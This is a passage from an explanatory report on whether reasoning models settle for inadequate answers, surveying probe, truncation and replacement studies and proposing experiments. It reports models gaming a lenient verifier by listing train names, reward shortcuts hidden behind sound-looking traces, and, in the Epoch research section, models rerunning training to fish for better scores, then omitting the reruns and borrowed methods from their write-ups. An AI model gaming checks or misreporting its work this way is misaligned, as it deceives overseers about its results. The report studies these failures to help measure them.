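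In an April 2026 experiment, described in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues found something similar in logic puzzles. They described a set of trains to a model, told it which ones were eastbound, and asked for a general rule that explained why. A proper rule might be that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name, which satisfies a checking program that only tests whether each train gets the right label.

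To detect this, they renamed the trains and checked the same answer again. The rule about red cars still works after the change, but a list of the old names doesn't. The number of GPT-5-mini answers that passed the first check but failed the second rose from 0 at low effort to 32 at medium and 84 at high. GPT-5 sometimes wrote its list in the form of a rule, in which a train is eastbound if it has this particular car, or that one, and so on.

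Across all the models, 458 of these shortcuts appeared in the harder half of the difficulty levels and 40 in the easier half. A model that couldn't find the rule may have fallen back on a list, much as models fell back on a user's wrong answer in Yang and colleagues' experiment. If so, the list isn't satisficing in the strict sense, because the model had no better rule to offer, though it could have said that it hadn't found one.

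The way developers reward models appears to matter more than effort alone. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one with the lenient check and one with the check that uses renamed trains. Only the first learned to exploit the difference between the checks. They also found no such shortcuts in models trained without automatically checked rewards. These results come from one type of puzzle, so it is unclear how far they generalize.

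These results suggest how to predict what higher effort will do on a given task. If a competition problem has a number up to 999 as its answer and the model can't reach an answer key, it can hardly pass without solving the problem, so extra effort goes into the missing steps. The same was true of the puzzles on which maximum reasoning stopped two models from giving in to a user. If the model has misread an image or lacks a fact, more steps usually change little. If the grader would accept something easier than the intended work, a model at higher effort is more likely to find it.

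## Tests of whether the answer depends on the reasoning trace

Raising the effort setting can show that a model does better when it reasons more, but not how the reasoning affected the answer. Suppose a model settles on an answer in the first paragraph of its trace, then writes three pages that look like checking. If the answer was right, those pages were wasted effort, but the model didn't satisfice, because there was no better answer to find. If the answer was wrong and real checking would have corrected it, the model satisficed, and the three pages only made the answer look checked.

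To distinguish these cases, researchers need to know when the model settled on its answer, whether that answer was right, and whether the same model could have found a better one, but most experiments address only the first of these questions.

### Three ways to find the commitment point

The commitment point is the place in a reasoning trace after which the model's final answer no longer changes. One way to look for it is to cut the trace short at different points and make the model reply at once, which gives a forced answer. Suppose the forced answers to a multiple-choice question are B before any reasoning, C after 20 percent of the trace, and B at every later cut. The model gave its final answer before any reasoning, but its commitment point comes somewhere after the 20 percent cut, because its answer there was C.

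The second way uses a probe, a small classifier whose input is the model's internal activity (the numbers the model computes while processing each token). Researchers record this activity during many traces and train the probe to predict each trace's final answer. They then apply the probe to partial traces on new questions. Unlike forcing an answer, using a probe doesn't interrupt the model.

The third way is to ask another model which answer, if any, the text so far implies. If a probe or a forced answer reveals the final answer well before the second model can infer it from the text, the reasoning may be performative, meaning that the text still presents the question as open after the answer is fixed internally.

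None of these methods observes a decision directly. A probe may respond to a clue in the question that makes one answer likely, and a forced answer may be an early guess that further reasoning would change. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found, for example, that models doing arithmetic could often give the right answer straight after the question, but their forced answers got worse partway through the trace. The paper counted a model as committed only once its forced answer was right and stayed right at every later cut, which happened near the end of the trace.

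In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) use "commitment point" in a different sense. They measured how uncertain models were about each next token, and looked for the stretch of the trace where this uncertainty best predicted a wrong answer. In some combinations of model and test, the opening of the trace predicted failure better than the whole trace did. They interpret this as a model locking onto a wrong approach early, and call the end of the most informative stretch the commitment point. This point describes a whole set of questions, so it can't show when a model settled on its answer to any one of them. But their analysis suggests that if a model keeps locking onto the same wrong approach, repeated attempts will agree and seem to confirm the mistake.

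### Early answers to easy questions

In *Reasoning Theater* (March 2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues compared all three methods on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, using two tests with four options per question. MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad knowledge test, mainly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond requires several steps of scientific reasoning. A probe that used one token at a time did little better than chance, so they used one that combines information from the whole trace up to that point. The reader was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could respond that the text didn't yet imply an answer.

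On MMLU, probes and forced answers identified the model's final answer with high accuracy from the beginning, long before the reader could. On GPQA, all three methods were much less accurate at first and improved gradually.

To put a number on the gap, Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly each method's accuracy rose over the trace. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 0.80 to 1.00 while the reader's rises from 0.30 to 1.00. The rises are 0.20 and 0.70, so the gap measure is 0.50. A value near 0 means that the two improved at the same pace. These are the results:

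| Model and test | Probe compared with reader | Forced answer compared with reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A probe that stayed 40 points ahead of the reader throughout would give a gap of 0, because the measure doesn't count a constant lead. DeepSeek-R1's gap of 0.012 therefore doesn't prove that the text kept readers fully informed. For GPT-OSS, the gap on GPQA was still about half its gap on MMLU.

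In a DeepSeek-R1 trace on the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the phrase and went through the four options three times, although the probe was more than 90 percent confident of its answer from the start. On a question about Python 3, the probe also reached 90 percent confidence, but in an answer that fits Python 2. At step 38, the trace discussed the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to the right answer. The answer can therefore still change after the probe reaches high confidence.

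Boppana and colleagues also counted how often DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization on MMLU. This happened 2.0 times per hundred steps in traces where the probe stayed at least 90 percent confident throughout, and 4.5 times per hundred in the others. Visible changes of mind were therefore more common when the model was actually uncertain.

The timing was less consistent. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a sharp shift in the probe's confidence. This pattern didn't hold on GPQA, and in GPT-OSS the written reconsideration tended to come before the shift in the probe's confidence. The results also changed with the size of the window.

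If a model has already settled on an answer, stopping it early should barely reduce its accuracy. Boppana and colleagues report that stopping when the probe was confident saved up to 80 percent of tokens on MMLU and 30 percent on GPQA, with similar accuracy. In one set of results for DeepSeek-R1, stopping at 95 percent confidence saved 68 percent of the tokens on MMLU but kept only 97 percent of the original accuracy. At that rate, a model that had been right on 90 percent of the questions would now be right on about 87 percent.

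Most of the discarded text on MMLU therefore made no difference to whether the answer was right. This is good evidence of wasted effort but weak evidence about satisficing, because the probe predicts the model's final answer whether it is right or wrong. The gap measure therefore doesn't distinguish committing early to a right answer from committing early to a wrong one.

### Decisions made before the reasoning starts

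Some of a model's decisions can be predicted before it writes any reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (April 2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues studied how two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, decide whether to use a tool such as a weather service. They trained a probe on each model's internal activity just before the first reasoning token.

Given one request for which the model went on to use a tool and one for which it didn't, the probe scored the first higher more than 90 percent of the time in all four combinations of model and test, and more than 95 percent of the time in three. Its predictions became less accurate early in the trace and then recovered. The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end more than 80 percent of the time, so the trace may have changed some decisions.

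Good prediction doesn't prove that the model had decided. Some requests came with no tools available, and anyone could predict the outcome from that. Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore tried to change the decisions by altering the internal activity:

v = average activity before using a tool − average activity before not using one

new activity = original activity + αv

The number α sets how strongly the model is pushed toward using a tool, or away from it when α is negative. At the strongest setting, the push reversed between 11 and 79 percent of decisions when the models reasoned, depending on the model, the test and the direction. A push taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

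In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool changed the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play the song. With the push, it reasoned that the user must want the volume tool and set the volume to 100. Such rationalizing was common. Two other models classified how Qwen's traces had changed. In one test, they agreed on how to classify 58 cases where the push had made Qwen use a tool. In 53 of those cases, the trace invented facts or intentions to support the new decision.

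Reasoning even made Qwen easier to push. In the same test, the strongest push toward a tool reversed 62 percent of decisions with reasoning and 29 percent without. A trace that independently checked the model's first impression should have made reversals rarer.

However, Esakkiraja and colleagues kept applying the push while the model wrote its trace, so the push may have worked by distorting the reasoning. The experiment shows that this internal signal influences the decision, but not that the decision was final before the reasoning began. An early decision may also be a good one, since deliberation is unnecessary when a question about the weather obviously calls for the weather tool.

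### Measuring effort by cutting the trace

Forced answers can also measure how much of a trace a model needed. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) wanted to detect models that earn a reward by a shortcut instead of doing the intended task. They expected such a model to be able to earn the reward after only a small part of its trace, even if the rest reads like careful work.

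They cut each trace at several points, forced an answer at each one, and calculated the average reward. They then plotted the reward against the share of the trace they had kept. The area under this curve is the score. Here is an example with made-up rewards:

| Share of trace kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that takes a shortcut | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
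| Model that works through the task | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.31 |

If straight lines join the points, the area for the first model is

0.25 × (0.8/2 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0 + 1.0/2) = 0.95

A high score means little effort, because the model could earn most of the reward without most of its trace.

Wang and colleagues trained some models on mathematics and programming tasks that had a shortcut, and others on the same kinds of task without one. Scores on the measure rose sharply as models learned to take the shortcut, and stayed flat in the other models. Trace length changed in much the same way in both groups, so it did not reveal the shortcut. The measure also detected shortcuts much better than a large model that read the traces, because the written reasoning often looked sound.

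The score depends on the share of the trace that was necessary, though, not on the amount of work. Suppose a model finishes all its useful reasoning by token 200, earning no reward if cut off before that point and full reward afterward. The area is 0.33 if the trace ends at token 300 and 0.80 if it continues to token 1,000, although the useful work is the same.

A model that already knows the answer also gets a high score, so Wang and colleagues compare each score with the same model's average before training. A high score alone still doesn't establish satisficing, because a model may take a shortcut when it can't solve the problem.

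### Replacing parts of the trace

If a passage in a reasoning trace contributes nothing to the answer, replacing it should leave the answer unchanged. Li, Yang and colleagues tested this in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), as part of a study of nine models on seven reasoning tests. At each step of a trace, they estimated from the model's internal activity whether it had settled on the right answer, and checked whether that answer had appeared in the text. The two measures matched on 61.9 percent of steps.

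Of the mismatches they detected, 58.0 percent were steps at which the internal estimate had stopped changing but the text kept going. Replacing the text of such steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which was indistinguishable from zero, while replacing other steps did more damage. (The 58.0 percent is a share of the mismatches, so it doesn't mean that most reasoning is idle.)

The internal estimate tracked only the probability of the correct answer, so it could detect when a model had found the right answer and kept writing, but not when it had settled on a wrong one. The study therefore provides evidence of wasted effort but none for or against satisficing.

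Replacement tests can also exaggerate the importance of a trace's final steps. Traces often end with a line that states the answer, and models tend to follow that line instead of working out the conclusion again. An experimenter who damages the last few steps may also change the stated answer. When *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) removed only this line from worked solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, damage to the final steps had nearly 20 times less effect in a model with 3 billion parameters.

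*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models sometimes gave the right final answer after a corrupted trace, and that some still did when the experimenters removed the question and left only the corrupted trace. Without the question, these models couldn't have ignored the trace and solved the problem again. A right answer after a corrupted trace therefore doesn't prove that the model made no use of the trace.

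Models can learn to answer correctly without learning to write valid reasoning traces. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on grade-school mathematics problems with the reasoning swapped between unrelated problems. The models never wrote a valid trace, yet they correctly answered 82 percent of problems that resembled the training problems. The paper cautions that a model that writes an invalid trace may still have done useful reasoning internally.

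### Why meaningless text can help

Each token a model processes adds a round of computation, so even a row of dots could in principle help it work out an answer. Ordinary models showed no such benefit in early tests, but some recent models do.

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) put filler, such as dots or counting sequences, between a question and the model's answer. With filler, DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations rose from 31 to 61 percent, and Kimi K2's from 18 to 36 percent. The gain was smaller on questions that required adding two remembered facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, where DeepSeek V3 improved from 21 to 24 percent.

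Brauer and colleagues followed some of this hidden work in the models' internal activity. In the addition task, the first number (74 for tungsten) tended to appear early in the filler and the second (6 for carbon) later. The sum appeared just before the answer when the model was right, but when it was wrong, the two numbers were often present without the sum.

Brauer and colleagues found that this information affected the model's answers. They copied the stored results at the dots from one question into another that added the same number to a different fact. The first question's answer then typically rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers to the second, and in 13 percent of cases the model gave that answer.

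Extra computation can't explain every benefit of filler, however. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tried 17 kinds of filler. All of them helped the model Qwen3-235B count variables in computer code, but none helped it with multi-step arithmetic. In one multiplication test, filler still helped when they prevented its tokens from using the question. The model couldn't have used those tokens to work on the problem, so the filler may have helped by changing how the model distributed its attention.

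These results make the replacement tests harder to interpret. If an experimenter replaces a passage with other text of similar length, the model loses the words but can still do most of the computation that the extra tokens allow. Unchanged accuracy then shows that the wording didn't matter, but the passage might still have helped by giving the model more computation.

Cutting the trace short removes both its remaining text and the computation the model would have done while writing it. Li and colleagues also tried this, and accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher when they cut at an apparently idle step than at a random one. This supports their view that the later text was unnecessary, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because a random cut will often come before the model has found the answer.

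### Early mistakes that survive the checking

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) distinguished text that adds nothing after a right answer from a failure to correct a wrong one. They studied eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another model to find every place where a trace reached a possible answer, then marked each answer right or wrong.

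Depending on the model, between 16.8 and 47.8 percent of the tokens came after the first possible answer. This later text raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. More than 90 percent of the time, the next answer in the trace matched the one before. Changes from a wrong answer to a right one were mostly below 2 percent.

A model may be satisficing when it repeats a wrong answer, whereas text that repeats a right answer only provides reassurance. The 2 percent figure understates the value of checking because most first answers were already right. Suppose a model's first answer is right on 80 of 100 problems and its final answer is right on 83. Later reasoning has then corrected at least 3 of the 20 mistakes, or 15 percent. The model may be unable to solve many of the other 17 problems, and Kang and colleagues couldn't tell which ones it could have solved.

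*The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined wrong answers by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reasons about images. In 33.8 percent of them, the model had settled on the wrong option by the middle of its trace and never changed it. The later reasoning did not correct these mistakes, but this doesn't show that better checking would have.

*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) asked a model an everyday question about whether to walk or drive, for which the right answer was to drive. In 210 attempts, the model chose walking 194 times and driving 10 times, 9 of those 10 with reasoning turned on. Such a persistent mistake looks more like a misunderstanding than a skipped check, but the evidence comes from a single question.

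Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, collected 484 failed attempts at hard mathematics problems by four models. Another model, given the correct answers, labeled 89 percent of the attempts as containing an early wrong assumption that later reflection or checking had failed to correct. Human annotators agreed with 93 percent of its judgments in a sample of 100.

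Chen and colleagues then compared what happened when a model restarted from different points in traces like these. They could go back to just before the wrong assumption, or keep it and continue from a later point where the model had tried to check its work. They gave each method the same number of attempts:

| Model | Right after restarting before the wrong assumption | Right after continuing from a later check | Right after continuing from a random point |
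|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.9% | 9.5% | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-8B | 16.5% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17.5% | 6.7% | 4.3% |

The models could therefore solve some of these problems, but were less likely to do so once they had made the wrong assumption. Their failures on those problems meet the working definition of satisficing, because the same weights could give a better answer. The failures also look effortful, because the traces contained checks, though these didn't find the error. But more than 80 percent of the restarts also failed. In most of these cases there is no evidence that the model could have done better, and inability is the simpler explanation.

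An approach that a model has abandoned can still affect its answer. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) took 240 wrong traces by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B and found passages where the model had tried an approach and given up on it. They cut the trace after such a passage and let the model continue, either with the passage in place or without it. Deleting the passage raised the chance of a right answer by about 8 to 14 percentage points. Removing DeepSeek-R1's last failed approach, for example, raised it from 9.7 to 23.8 percent. These models also fell short of what they could do, but because of distracting text rather than too little work.

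Restarting a trace or deleting part of it shows that the model could have reached a better answer, but not that it would have done so by checking its work. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing how well models check their work by starting their traces with unhelpful text and letting them continue. Some of the text contained mistakes, some addressed a different question, and some was empty rambling such as "Let me break this down step by step."

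All of these openings lowered accuracy, even though most of the models could identify the rambling and irrelevant text as unhelpful when asked directly. In 29 of 30 failures by the largest model after a short irrelevant opening, the trace included an apparent reconsideration, but the model was rechecking details of the wrong problem without detecting the error.

Yang and colleagues then added the sentence "But wait, let me think again" to the unhelpful text. This raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points when the text contained mistakes or a full solution to a slightly different question. The added sentence didn't indicate where the error was, so the models could evidently correct some of these mistakes but hadn't done so unprompted. Even then, they reached at most about half of their normal accuracy. Newer models might recover better from their own errors, since the researchers planted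 these mistakes and tested small and mid-sized models from early 2025.

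## What is seen in long real-world tasks

Most paid work has no answer key, and a client who gets a tidy report may not notice that a better one was possible. Satisficing should therefore be harder to detect in such work than on a logic puzzle. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has tested models on jobs that its own staff do.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October 2026 round. Six leading models did 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

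Epoch graded the results against the standards it sets for its employees, so a score of 100 percent would mean it could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 percent of the requirements. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every result if a person had submitted it.

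Newer models still fell short of the employee standard in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met it on any task. In hand grading, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent. Two Claude models did reach the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analyzed a data center.

Small shortfalls add up across requirements, as they did across the groups of sixteen answers in Kelly and colleagues' test. A model that met each of ten independent requirements 82 percent of the time would meet all ten only 14 percent of the time, and one at 65 percent would do so about 1 percent of the time. Epoch also removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. If a test keeps losing its easiest tasks, every model will tend to fail it, even as the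 models improve.

The two leading models in November were 17 points apart on Epoch's real-world tasks, even though they roughly tie on its index of general ability, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored lower, may be less thorough, but it may instead have less of the judgment that the tasks require. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade, so the index may measure little of that judgment.

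### Stopping at the first draft

On the research tasks, Hong found that models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the key findings. A model could have relied on its first attempt because the draft reached its aspiration level, as in Simon's theory, because it couldn't improve the draft, or because it didn't know that Epoch wanted something better.

The models also preferred their own output to better human work. A stopping rule depends on being able to tell whether an option is good enough. If a model rates its own draft above a better human one, it may stop at that draft even with a high aspiration level. That looks more like a failure to recognize that the draft falls short than a willingness to settle for less. The model might still be able to improve the draft if someone told it what was wrong.

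In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Astra may have been unable to spot the flaw, or it may have taken the first explanation that gave it something to report. Ignorance of the standard is less plausible, because ruling out a faulty setup is a basic part of research. (Human researchers miss such things too. The token limit in Gong and colleagues' study of social reasoning may have had a similar effect.)

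Asking Astra why those runs had failed would almost reveal the flaw. A fairer follow-up would ask it to recheck the setup of several experiments, including some sound ones, without saying which had problems.

Fable 5.1 designed a cluttered graphic, more likely because it didn't know Epoch's standard than because it stopped too soon. An Epoch designer given the same task produced a clean, simple chart. The model had many examples of Epoch's style, but examples don't show which features matter. If it matched the designer once Epoch told it to limit each chart to one main point, it probably hadn't worked out the standard from the examples, but if a plain request for a better chart was enough, it had stopped too soon.

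Reused ideas are just as hard to interpret. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a post about training an image classifier as fast as possible, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 failed to add any new ideas to the best existing program. They started from the previous record holder and mostly made minor changes. Most of their gains came from shortening the training, which went from 10.5 passes through the training images to between 9.0 and 9.75 in every run.

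A later model, Fable, added new ideas to the stronger program, so better solutions existed. But its success doesn't show that Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 could have found them. Minor changes may have been the best those models could do.

The length of a task doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98 percent of its runs at the base difficulty of Slay the Spire, a strategy game that takes long stretches of unaided play. The game clearly defines winning and losing, whereas Epoch's models did worst on open-ended tasks that required judgment. However, a clear standard doesn't make up for a lack of ability, and Astra won only 17 percent of its runs at the hardest difficulty, where top human players win an estimated 85 percent.

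Research outside Epoch also suggests that models handle the well-defined parts of a project better than the rest. In two case studies from AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results.

### Inventing a training method

In Epoch's most demanding test, models had to do a whole research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to invent a new technique for improving a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with SDPO, a human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

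By a generous measure, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain over a strong existing method, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of time and excluded improvements that broke the rules of the task, the figure fell to 15 percent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

Both models nevertheless reported better results than their methods justified. As they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by luck more likely. Suppose a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point across runs. A single run will show no gain on average, but the best of ten runs will show a gain of about 1.5 points, and the best of twenty about 1.9.

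In the transcripts, both models recognized that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described some reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model it was training). In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures, while Sol left them out of its own. Both models also described their methods in detail, although the methods had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work those methods drew on.

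Ignorance of the standard therefore doesn't explain the reruns well. Owen and Bye don't call them deliberate cheating, because confusion or incoherent behavior could also have contributed.

The failure to invent a good method looks more like inability, and a follow-up by Epoch supports this. Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, so the model no longer needed to come up with the idea, but its score still didn't match the original. If Fable 5's only problem had been settling for a mediocre idea, the paper should have fixed it. The result suggests that the model also had trouble carrying the idea out, though it might have settled for a poor implementation.

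Two newer models had probably encountered SDPO in training, but they didn't match it either. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO in its write-up, although it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments had negative results. This may have been premature, since the method was known to work. To find out whether Fable 5.1 could have fixed its version, Epoch would need to restart it from that point and tell it to keep looking for the fault.

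The models may have been unable to match SDPO, but their write-ups need a different explanation, since reporting the reruns would have taken only a sentence or two about something they had already done. Asking each model to list its reruns and the earlier methods it had used would show whether it could give an accurate account. If it could, the original write-up would meet the working definition of satisficing. But saving effort would hardly explain why an otherwise detailed write-up omitted the facts that made the result look worse.

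### Cheating can take more work

Cheating means getting credit for a task in a way that the person who set it would reject. For example, an agent might be asked to make a program run twice as fast. If it makes the program 30 percent faster, reports that figure and stops, although it could have done better, it is satisficing without cheating. If it spends hours finding a way to tamper with the timer, it is cheating but saving little work. If it stores the expected test results instead of speeding up the calculation, and says the job is done, it may be both satisficing and cheating.

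The reruns in Epoch's test belong in the same category as the tampered timer, because they took computing time that the models could have spent on new ideas. GPT-5.6-Sol also looks up official software fixes more often at high effort, and this belongs in the same category.

The remedies differ too. In the image-classifier experiments, the testers ran each solution 200 times to measure its speed. Averaging the results shrinks the random error by a factor of about 14 (√200), so a model gains little from one lucky run. This guards against fishing for good scores but gives a model no particular reason to look beyond its first workable idea.

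### Asking again, stating the standard and adding a check

Three changes to a task like Epoch's would help separate the explanations. These are the results to expect if only one explanation applies:

| Change to the task | The model couldn't do better | It didn't know the standard | It stopped at what looked acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for another attempt without saying what was wrong | Work stays poor | Work changes but misses the same requirements | Work improves |
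| State the standard at the start | Work stays poor | Work improves | Work may improve |
| Reject work until it passes a check | Work keeps failing, or the model finds a way around the check | Work improves if the check explains what is missing | Work improves |

Asking again is the simplest of these, but the graders have to allow for luck. The better of two attempts will usually beat a single attempt, even if the model puts no more work into the second. The graders should therefore score only the revised version and compare it with a fresh attempt by the same model. They should also ask for revisions of good work, because if they ask only when the work is poor, the model can infer from the request that something is wrong.

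The stated standard must not reveal the mistake. For Astra's pilot experiment, it should be a general instruction to rule out faults in the setup, without a reminder to check the token limit.

A reasoning trace can help show whether the model knew the standard, as the transcripts did for the reruns. Outside testers can't always see the trace. OpenAI gave METR, an organization that tests AI models, access to the raw traces for an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and required approval of the published account (METR, 2026).

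Testers could also repeat each task at several effort settings. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, a document about the model's abilities and risks, shows how performance changes with reasoning effort. A similar curve for Epoch's tasks would show whether the models could have done better with more effort, although people would have to grade every additional report and chart by hand.

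## How to test whether longer reasoning reduces satisficing

People can grade only a limited number of reports and charts by hand. Questions with known answers are less like paid work, but a program can grade thousands of replies to them, so an experimenter can vary several conditions at once.

The closest published design is in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, October 2026). Kraishan gave seven models 30 short management scenarios, each in a neutral version and a version with an irrelevant addition, such as a number that might pull an estimate toward it. Kraishan set the reasoning limit at 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens and measured how far the addition moved the answers. That movement did not reliably shrink in any model as reasoning increased.

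However, the limits barely controlled how long the models reasoned. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 437 tokens under the 1,024-token limit and only 620 under the highest one. GPT-5.1 averaged between 116 and 118 tokens under all three limits above zero, and DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the 1,024-token limit in 79 percent of its replies. The scenarios also had no answer key, so Kraishan couldn't tell whether a model was capable of a better answer.

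A stronger experiment would, like Kraishan's, hold the questions fixed while changing the amount of reasoning. It would add questions with right answers and record which ones each model can solve.

### Finding out what the model can solve

Logic puzzles with four possible answers suit this test. Software can write new ones, confirm that each has exactly one right answer, and count the clues needed to reach it.

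The model first makes 20 attempts at each puzzle under favorable conditions, including the highest effort setting, plenty of tokens, a new random order of answers each time, and an instruction to test every answer against the clues. A puzzle counts as solvable if at least 16 attempts are right, the 80 percent threshold Yang and colleagues used. A blind guesser would reach that threshold on fewer than one puzzle in a million. A puzzle counts as beyond the model if at most 8 attempts are right, because a blind guesser would stay within that limit 96 percent of the time. The experimenter sets aside the puzzles in between.

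A puzzle can pass this 20-attempt test by luck. If the model's true accuracy on a puzzle is 70 percent, it will still get 16 or more attempts right about 24 percent of the time, and the puzzle will count as solvable. When the model then scores about 70 percent in the main experiment, it will seem to have got worse. The experimenter should therefore repeat the favorable conditions on the chosen puzzles and use only the new score as the benchmark.

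Yang and colleagues avoided this circularity by using replies from other conversations. They also asked two models each reasoning question five more times without user pressure, and none of the new attempts contradicted the original classification.

The instruction to test every answer also helps identify which puzzles the model can solve. If we identified them from ordinary high-effort replies, the model would almost certainly do well on those puzzles at high effort. If we use replies to this more favorable prompt instead, ordinary high-effort replies can still fall short. Such a shortfall would be the clearest evidence of satisficing, because the model had room to continue and stopped.

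### Varying effort, difficulty and stakes

The model then answers each solvable puzzle under every combination of these conditions:

| Condition | Versions |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Fast reply; low effort; high effort; filler as long as the high-effort trace |
| Stated stakes | None; a sentence saying that someone will act on the answer |
| "Don't know" | Not offered; offered as a fifth choice |
| Order of the four answers | Original; reversed |

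That makes 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 versions of each puzzle. With five attempts at each version, 1,000 puzzles require 160,000 replies, each in a fresh conversation. The experiment also requires inserting filler into replies, which not every provider allows.

The puzzles vary in difficulty and can come in matched pairs, like those of Yang and colleagues. Both questions in a pair use the same list of clues, so a model can't do worse on the hard one merely because it has more text to read.

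The sentence about stakes might say that a hospital ward will use the schedule the model works out. It shouldn't announce a penalty for mistakes, because a penalty could make "don't know" the best reply. Even a plain statement of importance could justify more caution, so the effect of stakes on accuracy should be measured in the versions that don't offer "don't know".

When "don't know" is available, it should stay at the bottom of the list in both orders, and the instructions should otherwise be identical. The experiment also needs puzzles for which "don't know" is the right reply, which software can create by removing clues until two answers fit. Equal effort on easy and hard versions of these puzzles doesn't necessarily indicate carelessness. In the human comparison by Tsvilodub and colleagues, people tended to take longer over hard mathematics problems than easy ones when the problems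 had answers, but difficulty made no difference when they had none.

Kraishan's results show why the experimenter should record the length of every trace. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) gives another example. Raising the effort setting of Claude Opus 5 increased the share of replies with any reasoning from 0 to 21.8 percent, but the model's preference for particular answer positions didn't change. Because so few replies contained any reasoning, this is weak evidence about how reasoning affects that preference.

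Trace length is a poor substitute for the effort setting in the analysis because what happens in the trace affects its length. Betley and colleagues asked models how many spots there are on all living giraffes, and said that money would go to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. For Claude Opus 4.6, the donation required an estimate below 40 million. The model began at 54 million and revised its estimate down to 36 million, repeatedly writing that it was being honest. If it had started at 35 million, its trace might have been much shorter.

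Longer traces can accompany worse answers without causing them. *BiasTrace* (2026) found that longer traces predicted biased outputs, but some questions may produce both bias and long deliberation. Giving the model every puzzle at every reasoning setting avoids this problem.

### What to measure

The simplest measure is the format effect, meaning the number of puzzles on which the model chooses a different answer when the order is reversed. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) found that moving the options or the right answer in GPQA Diamond usually shifted reasoning models' scores by more than 5 percentage points. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models performed more evenly across positions than other models when a question came with several documents. It compared different models, however, so their training could explain the improvement.

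The test should count justified and unjustified "don't know" answers separately. The answer is justified only when a puzzle is unanswerable or beyond the model. If both counts rise together, the model has become more cautious, not better at judging what it can solve. Survey researchers also track several signs of satisficing at once, since a respondent who abandons one shortcut may adopt another. Silber, Struminskaya and colleagues tracked three signs, including "don't know" answers and choosing the first option, in a six-wave experiment with a German online panel.

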